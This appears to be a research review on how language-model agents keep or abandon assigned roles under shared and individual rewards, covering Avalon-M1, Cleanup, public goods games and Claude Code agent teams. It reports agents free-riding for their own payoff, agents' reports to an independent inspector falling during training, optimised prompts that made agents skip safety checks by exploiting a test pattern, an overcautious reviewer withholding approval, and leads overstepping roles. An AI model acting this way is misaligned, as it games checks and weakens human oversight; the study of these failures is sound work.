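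In a stag hunt, eight agents could each take a guaranteed payoff or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to co-operate. The share that tried for the larger payoff fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents increasingly justified the safe choice by the risk that others wouldn't join in, but they didn't give explicitly selfish reasons more often.

These games let players gain at the group's expense, so they don't test free-riding under a team reward. But the results suggest that training on a team reward didn't give the agents a general reluctance to free-ride. A company that moved the same agents to individual rewards couldn't count on them to keep co-operating.

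### Waiting, deadlines and reassignment

Several features of Avalon-M1 may have helped its specialists keep to their roles. One is a waiting tool that suspends an agent until a message or report arrives. A tester can use it while a builder finishes the code. Unlike the packer in the warehouse, the tester loses out only if the whole organisation earns less as a result. If all the specialists wait at once, the software wakes the chief agent and shows it how many turns each specialist has taken since it last checked.

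Zarov and colleagues did discourage inaction by the organisation as a whole. In some environments an organisation could lose points, so scoring zero by doing nothing might look like a good result. In several of these environments, they excluded attempts that earned nothing from the training data. This gives an organisation no credit for doing nothing, but doesn't penalise an individual agent for waiting.

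The deadline is also shared. An organisation keeps whatever it has earned when time runs out, so dividing the work helps if it gets more done by then. Finishing early earns no bonus, and a specialist has no deadline of its own that might draw it away from a slow but necessary job. The time limit probably mattered most on long tasks, since only 35 to 50 per cent of attempts typically used all the available time.

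The chief agent can also hire and fire specialists during a task and change which tools they can use. If an organisation has too many testers, the chief agent can replace one with a builder, so no tester has to abandon its role for the work to get done. This change responds to the needs of the task, so it wouldn't count as role instability.

Zarov and colleagues tested none of these features separately, so their results do not show what kept the roles stable. They report no training runs without the waiting tool or the deadline, or with a fixed set of specialists. They also did not add an idle penalty or compare the shared reward with individual ones. Their tests do show when a trained organisation is useful. They varied the number of specialists, compared the organisation with eight agents that worked independently, and limited the research phase of a task to between 3 and 20 minutes. Under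 these time limits, the organisation did worse than a single agent only at 3 minutes.

The model may also have learned a good deal about teamwork before it trained on the shared reward. It had already trained on human writing, and Zarov and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. They acknowledge that this earlier training, and a design that starts with a chief agent, may have influenced the roles. Reinforcement learning made lead engineers more common, but it didn't have to create the role from scratch.

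The amount of training data probably also helped. Each update used about 3,200 attempts at first and 14,400 by the end, enough to average out some of the noise that comes from giving every agent the same credit. Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work with hundreds of agents.

Smaller experiments have had less success with a single shared reward. *LangMARL* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn from a critic's assessment of each agent's contribution. When the researchers replaced these assessments with one global reward, performance fell clearly in both a cooking game and Pistonball, where a row of pistons must move a ball. With individual credit, two coding agents that had both been solving problems came to specialise, one in writing code and the other in reviewing it. Avalon-M1 shows that useful roles can develop without individual credit, but individual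 credit may make them easier to learn.

### Cleaners and apple pickers

Simpler agents had developed roles under shared rewards before Avalon-M1. A common test is Cleanup, a game set on a map with a river and an orchard. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, but apples stop growing if too much waste builds up in the river. Cleaning the river earns nothing directly, so an agent rewarded individually does best by picking apples while others clean.

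Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents on this game in three pairs. They gave each agent a weighted mixture of three rewards:

reward = ψ × own points + φ × pair's average + ω × average of all six

The weights add up to 1. The researchers tried 21 mixtures, giving every agent the same one, and ran the training eight times for each mixture. The agents earned least when only their own points counted, but full sharing didn't earn them the most. In the table, the middle columns are calculated from the formula, and the roles come from a typical run.

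| Weights: own, pair, all | Agent's gain from picking an apple | Gain if its partner picks it | Gain if another pair picks it | Roles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers | 299.4 |

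With full sharing, all six agents would have earned more if two of the four cleaners had started picking apples, but the cleaners didn't learn to switch. Each cleaner already received a sixth of every apple, so picking one that another agent would otherwise have taken didn't change its reward.

When an agent's own points had a weight of 0.2, an apple it picked was worth 2.5 times as much to it as one picked by another agent. This drew two more agents into the orchard. The shared part of the reward still made cleaning worthwhile for the other two, as long as their work let the others pick enough extra apples.

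Too much individual reward brings free-riding back. When the pairs gave 0.4 of the weight to their own points, one agent that might have become a cleaner spent part of its time picking apples and relied on another pair's cleaner. At 0.2, two pairs each had one cleaner and one picker.

The individual part of the mixture helps an agent learn what its own actions achieve, and the shared part rewards work that earns points only through other agents' actions. The best balance probably depends on the task. In the fully shared version of Cleanup, more individual reward helped because too few agents were picking, which earns points directly. If too few had been cleaning, more individual reward would probably have made the shortage of cleaners worse.

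Team size also matters. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) put all the agents in one team that shared its points equally. Average reward was highest with two or four agents, when half of them cleaned and half picked. In the team of four, the two cleaners divided the river between them. With six agents, three became cleaners, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river and added few apples.

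The researchers argue that sharing rewards helps agents learn at first but hinders them as the team grows. An agent working alone receives no reward when it cleans, but with a partner in the orchard it may receive half an apple's reward at that moment, which encourages it to clean again. In larger teams, the average reward depends less on any one agent's actions. The researchers prove that, in the limit of a very large team, the reward carries no information about an agent's own actions.

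Avalon-M1 has nine agents, more than the number at which the Cleanup teams began to duplicate work. But its agents can read one another's records and discuss who should do what. Their model had also already learned what a tester does, whereas the Cleanup agents had to learn everything by trial and error.

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to play Cleanup. When each agent had its own small set of trainable weights and all agents received the same team reward, some became cleaners and others apple eaters, although nobody had assigned those roles. When the agents shared one set of trainable weights, they drifted towards identical behaviour. Avalon-M1's agents also share their weights, so the chief agent's different job descriptions may be what lets them specialise.

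Mao and Perrault also trained pairs of agents to play Overcooked, a cooking game. In a kitchen where one agent could do everything, one learned to do the whole task while its partner idled, and the team's reward was still high. In another layout, neither agent could complete an order without handing items to the other, and the same training method produced teamwork. This fits Amir and colleagues' model, in which a team reward favours specialists only if the formula makes their combined work worth more.

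### Emergent roles and assigned roles

No agent in Cleanup is assigned to clean, so if a cleaner starts picking apples when the river is clean, the team may be adapting well. Roles that emerge from a team reward last as long as they help the agents earn it, or until the agents learn a better way to earn it. A designer may want an assigned role to last even when leaving it would raise the reward, as with a checker that must not write the reports it checks.

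Avalon-M1 falls between these cases. Its specialists have assigned roles, but the chief agent that assigns them earns the same reward and can change them at any time. If a designer had instead told every organisation to make one specialist responsible for each component of its code, the training pressure that reduced such plans from 71 to 36 per cent would have pushed the agents to abandon their assignments. This would count as role instability only if the team did worse as a result.

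Behaviour that the shared reward leaves out may be especially fragile. In one of Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, agents could take control from a human committee or report concerns to an independent inspector. None took control in 300 runs. Early in training, agents reported to the inspector in every run, but from step 100 onwards they did so in at most 7 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, though they didn't test this. In a different test, where engineers could report a doctored safety document, reporting fell and then recovered.

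Emergent roles are most attractive when a designer can't tell in advance how to divide a problem. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), teams learned from earlier collaborations how to organise their roles and discussions, using only 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level questions. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for their strongest member given the same amount of computation. They gained most on tasks where agents could recognise correct reasoning once one of them had produced it. The study didn't test a team reward, but it shows that agents can sometimes find a useful division of labour without a designer's plan.

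Keeping to an assigned role can hold a team back. Yang and colleagues studied teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. Removing the role instructions didn't make a team's first submitted answer less accurate, and when that answer was wrong, teams without roles corrected it more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark. In teams with roles, the reviewer often withheld approval, so those teams submitted fewer answers and received less feedback from an outside evaluator.

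Yang and colleagues tested one model on 400 problems, keeping the role instructions but submitting an answer after every round, whether or not the reviewer approved. The share of wrong first answers that the team later corrected rose from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent. The reviewer had been following its instructions, but its caution had given the team fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

A shared reward for the final answer would probably train such a reviewer to approve answers more readily. That would be an improvement in this experiment, where a wrong answer only used up some of the team's limited attempts and brought back a hint, but a serious failure if approval sent a payment or released a drug dose.

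## What makes a role hold: instructions, payoffs and permissions

The same reward can lead one language-model agent to abandon its role while another keeps to its own, as happened with the two packers in the warehouse experiment. More recent experiments help to explain such differences by varying the prompt, the payoffs and the model.

### When a persona outweighs a payoff

A persona is a short description of who an agent is and what it cares about. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether agents act on their personas when the payoffs favour something else. (The paper's title in January 2026 was *When Personas Override Payoffs*.)

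Four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist, for example, either pollutes or invests in clean production. In 41 scenarios, all four choosing the green option is a Nash equilibrium. In another 12, such as a trade embargo that makes polluting production seven times more profitable, the equilibrium is for the industrialist to pollute and the others to let it.

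Manoranjan and Gaikwad gave the agents either personas or neutral labels such as "Player 1", and either a full table of payoffs or only a story from which to infer the payoffs. The figures below are the percentages of runs that reached equilibrium in the 12 pollution scenarios, with 60 runs per cell.

| Model | Persona, story only | Persona, payoff table | No persona, story only | No persona, payoff table |
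|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With personas, agents never reached the equilibrium, even when they could see every payoff. A run counts as reaching it only if all four agents choose the matching option. No run with personas and a payoff table ended with all four choosing green either, so the agents must have split every time. One Qwen2.5-7B industrialist chose to pollute, citing the higher payoff. The personas prevented the joint outcome but did not stop every agent from following its own payoff.

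The agents didn't always follow their personas. The industrialist's persona included a preference for "profitability and flexibility", yet in one run the agent chose clean production and cited corporate responsibility. The model may have learned in training that good companies behave this way.

The neutral prompt removed the persona, but it also told agents to choose "based on the payoff information provided", so part of the effect may come from that instruction. Removing the personas didn't reliably lead to the equilibrium. In the 41 green scenarios, with the payoff table visible, it cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of reaching equilibrium from 74.6 to 16.6 per cent. Perhaps the talk of a strategic game led each agent to expect the others to be selfish, which would make the green choice look risky.

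Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of the persona text and got between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average. One version told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style. This version comes closest to directly testing identity against reward, but they don't report its results separately.

The experiment shows that a few sentences in a prompt can matter as much as a full table of payoffs, at least for small models. It gives less evidence on whether a persona keeps agents to their own work, because the industrialist couldn't regulate and the government couldn't pollute, so no agent could act outside its role.

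### Free-riding by reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They might be better at spotting that they can earn more by letting others do the work. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game.

Seven agents play 15 rounds. Each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so it earns most by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens, rather than the 20 it would have if nobody contributed. Agents can also join a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt doesn't give them a goal.

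| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 |

The four ordinary models never free-rode by this measure, while o1-mini did so most of the time. In one round, the reason given in its output was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The pattern held for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini when the researchers changed the game's numbers and presented the game as a story, so it isn't specific to one prompt.

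With o3-mini, the average contribution rose at each higher reasoning setting, and free-riding disappeared at the medium setting before returning at the high one. The table therefore doesn't show that more reasoning steadily produces more free-riding. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the results may reflect how one company trained its early reasoning models.

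GPT-4o-mini, the model whose packer stayed at its station, also kept contributing in this public goods game even though doing so lowered its own payoff. This fits the idea that the model responds weakly to individual payoffs, but it is only a hint because the game has no roles to leave.

### What newer models do

Eleven models completed a repeated public goods game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less, so there was no general shift towards free-riding. People's contributions usually fall during such games.

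*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a test of three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The models responded mainly to how their partner played. In a version of the game where cooperating was best for both the agent and its partner, they cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. Reasoning seems to help a model work out what its payoffs favour, so whether it helps the team depends on those payoffs.

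*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. The models differed little in how well they coordinated and competed, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

Two comparisons in Affonso's data come close to isolating the effect of reasoning, and in both, extra reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in its ordinary form and 26.5 per cent in its "thinking" form. The two forms of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time.

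The rates also changed in opposite directions between model generations. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. If greater capability made models either selfish or cooperative, both companies' rates should have moved in the same direction.

Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. Most of the large models played only against programmed opponents, with one trial per combination, while the small ones also played each other. The larger Claude models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than the Haiku models, but part of that gap may come from the difference in opponents.

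### Understanding a payoff and acting on it

The scripted-partner experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* separates what a model understands from what it does. An agent can answer a question for its own reward of 0.35, or pay a fee *k* to find out which of its colleague's options is unsafe. Checking helps the team, but in a team of two the agent gains from it only if its share of the team reward is above

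0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, an agent whose share is below 45 per cent does better for itself by leaving its colleague uninformed.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all identified the better-paying choice every time. Sol followed it almost exactly, never checking when its share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above. Opus checked in 46.3 per cent of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 97.9 per cent. Opus and Fable sometimes wrote that checking would lower their payoff but that keeping the colleague from an unsafe choice mattered more.

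Fable behaved very differently when its partner was another model instead of a script. With a fee of 0.15, it checked in only 5.6 per cent of cases, and the pair never succeeded. The change may have been sensible, since the script guaranteed that checking would benefit the team and another model didn't. But designers can't assume a role will hold in a working team just because it held in a test with reliable partners.

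Among 14 open models, success didn't rise steadily with the number of parameters. OLMo3.1-32B pairs succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time, while pairs of the similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time.

Wording alone could change how an agent worked. The study used software that rewrites prompts to raise a team's score, and ran it three times on Opus 4.8. Each run produced a prompt that brought the pair to 100 per cent success. With one prompt, the agents checked at every opportunity. With the other two, they almost never checked, because they relied on the most attractive option in the test always being the unsafe one.

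When the researcher removed that pattern, success under the two shortcut prompts fell to 12.5 per cent, and it fell to zero when he reversed the pattern. The pair that checked stayed at 100 per cent. This resembles role drift, except that nobody retrained the model. Tuning a prompt only for the final result can produce instructions that, in effect, have the agent skip its job.

The study also tested a method that scores prompts on matched cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no shortcut works in all of them. With this method, Opus 4.8 and another commercial model, Muse Spark 1.1, checked, passed on the warning and used it reliably even when the pattern changed. The smaller open models also kept checking but often failed to use what they learned.

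These results suggest that training best explains why models differ given the same prompt and payoffs, and that wording best explains why one model behaves differently across set-ups. Capability matters mainly because an agent has to understand a payoff before it can respond to it, and recent models generally do. In the warehouse, training is therefore more likely than capability to explain the difference between gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini, though nobody has tested this there.

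### Role violations without a team reward

When there is no team reward, estimates of how often agents leave their roles vary widely. The rate in Cemri and colleagues' records was only 1.5 per cent. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, notes that the same researchers tried clearer role definitions and different ways of organising the agents, and found that these changes alone weren't enough to fix the teams' failures. They didn't expect better models to be enough either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that good design "requires organizational understanding".

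Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, found a much higher rate in ChatDev, a simulated software company. They studied the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, who discuss what a program should do before others write it. An agent overstepped its role in 46.4 per cent of 500 test cases when Qwen2.5-7B played both roles, and in 43.4 per cent when Llama-3.1-8B did.

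The two studies count different things. Cemri and colleagues looked for many kinds of failure across seven frameworks. Zhou and colleagues counted a case if either agent overstepped its role even once in ten turns, and they tested small models at the stage where ChatDev has the most trouble. Their rate for Qwen is 46.4 or 67.0 per cent, depending on how strictly they read the formatting marker that announces a decision.

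They also proposed a measure of role clarity. Software turns each role description and each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between agent *i*'s messages and role *j*. The measure converts these similarities into shares that add up to one for each agent:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

The number τ controls how sharply the shares favour the closest role. If every agent matched only its own role, the table of shares, P, would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Mathematicians call that table the identity matrix, I. The score is

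clarity = 1 / (1 + ‖P − I‖),

where ‖P − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables.

If two agents each have a share *p* for their own role, the distance is 2(1 − *p*). The score is 0.5 when the messages fit both roles equally well (*p* = 0.5) and about 0.91 when *p* = 0.95. The original models scored 0.53 and 0.50. If the score covers only these two agents, the measure barely distinguished the chief executive from the product officer.

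To help agents keep to their roles, Zhou and colleagues collected conversations in which both agents did so and trained the models to imitate them. They ran the training both with and without a penalty of −log pᵢᵢ, which grows as an agent's messages become less like its own role.

| | Original model | Trained on examples only | Examples and clarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: cases with overstepping (%) | 46.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
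| Llama: cases with overstepping (%) | 43.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen: clarity score | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Llama: clarity score | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The examples accounted for nearly all of the drop in overstepping. The penalty raised the clarity score, as expected when training aims at that score, but it hardly changed how often agents overstepped. The middle column also casts doubt on the clarity score as a measure, because overstepping almost disappeared there while the score stayed about the same.

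Overstepping may also have done little harm. On a separate set of software requests, the full training cut Qwen's rate of overstepping from 81.3 to 15.5 per cent, but its quality score rose only from 67.7 to 69.1, and the share of its programs that compiled fell slightly, from 97.1 to 95.6 per cent. Llama's quality score improved more, from 61.7 to 67.6. The quality scores combine compilation, a check for unfinished code and a measure of how closely the program's text matches the request, so a program that runs but does the wrong thing could still score well.

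ChatDev gave agents no payoff for overstepping their roles, and good examples of the role were enough to reduce overstepping. Before redesigning the reward, a developer who sees an agent doing a colleague's job should therefore check whether the agent gains anything by it.

### A lead agent that doesn't wait

The same question comes up with commercial products. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. One agent, the lead, divides a job into tasks and gives them to teammates, each a separate copy of Claude Code. The guide warns that the lead sometimes "starts implementing tasks itself instead of waiting for teammates", and suggests that the user tell the lead to wait until the teammates have finished.

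This is an off-role action in a working system, but the guide doesn't give a rate or a cause, so it isn't evidence that a reward caused it. The model may have learned from solo programming to start work as soon as it sees a task. The user's request may not have made clear that the lead should only coordinate, or a teammate may have seemed stuck. To show that the reward caused it, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different rewards and compare how often their leads took over.

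The harm a lead does by joining in also depends on which task it takes. Anthropic warns that two teammates editing the same file can overwrite each other's work, and a lead that edits a file a teammate is working on could do the same. If the lead takes a task that nobody has started, the team may simply finish sooner.

Leads can also make the opposite mistake and decide that the team is finished while tasks remain. The remedy is again a message, this time telling the lead to keep going. A user who puts either message into every prompt might fix one problem and make the other worse.

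### Reminders, locks, waiting and reassignment

Designers can keep an agent in its role by reminding it in the prompt, withholding tools, letting it wait, or giving it an approved way to change jobs. Claude Code uses some form of all four. None of these studies tests the four methods against one another, so the comparison here is based on how each one works.

Reminding an agent of its role is easy and can correct a misunderstanding, but the agent can still act outside that role and may do so if the reward is large enough. An agent can also follow a reminder too strictly. Claude Code teammates sometimes stop after an error, so a lead that obeys an instruction to wait for them could wait indefinitely. "Wait unless a teammate has failed" is a better instruction, provided the lead can tell when one has.

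Withholding tools works whatever the agent's incentives are. In Claude Code, a user can define a role with a fixed list of tools, so that a security reviewer can read files but not edit them. The limit has to cover every route to the same result, because a reviewer without an editing tool could still change a file through an unrestricted command line. Limiting tools also doesn't control what an agent writes in its messages, as with Yang and colleagues' planner. The guide describes these limits for teammates, but for an impatient lead it offers only the reminder.

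A permission step doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgement, either. A Claude Code teammate can work in read-only mode until it has a plan, which it then sends to the lead for approval. The software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so the approval isn't a second opinion. Later edits still go through the usual permission checks.

A waiting action lets an agent stop without inventing something to do. A Claude Code teammate that finishes its work goes idle, and the software notifies the lead. Teammates also can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Users can add a script that runs whenever a teammate is about to go idle and sends it back to work. Such a script carries the same risk of busywork as an idle penalty.

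Removing the penalty for waiting takes away only one reason to leave a role. Under the warehouse's written rule, the packer could still earn points by picking. An agent that waits also needs a reliable signal to resume. Teammates in Claude Code sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which keeps any task that depends on it blocked.

Reassignment lets agents change roles when the task requires it. In Claude Code, the lead can move a stuck teammate's work to another teammate or start a replacement. Teammates can also take the next unassigned task that isn't blocked, and a file lock stops two of them from claiming it at once. Noticing a failure and responding to it takes time, and if the lead mistakes a slow teammate for a failed one, two agents may do the same work. No teammate can take over as lead if the lead itself fails.

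Suppose the warehouse picker breaks down with 30 minutes left in the hour, when the staging area is empty. Working alone, the packer needs 80 seconds to pick and pack each item.

| What the packer does | Items shipped in the last 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Starts picking at once | 22 |
| Starts picking after a five-minute reassignment | 18 |
| Keeps waiting, or has no access to picking | 0 |

The approval procedure loses four items in this emergency, but it can prevent the packer from racing the picker for a keyboard on every ordinary day. A shorter delay would save more items after a real breakdown but cause more false alarms.

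| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open | If a colleague fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Confusion about the role | Leaving for a better reward | An obedient agent may wait forever |
| Withheld tools | The blocked action | The same work by another route | The agent can't step in |
| Free waiting | Busywork to avoid looking idle | Leaving for a better reward | Work stops until something wakes the agent |
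| Approved reassignment | Unagreed role changes, if the software enforces approval | Poor decisions by whoever approves | Work resumes after a delay |

A sensible combination for a picker and a packer would be to let the packer wait without a penalty and block it from picking unless the picker has been silent for too long. The block keeps the packer in its role even if it has an incentive to leave, and the timeout keeps a failed picker from stopping the whole warehouse.

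An author and a checker need a different rule. If the author fails, the software should start another author. It shouldn't give the checker permission to write the reports the checker will later check, even if no report goes out for an hour.
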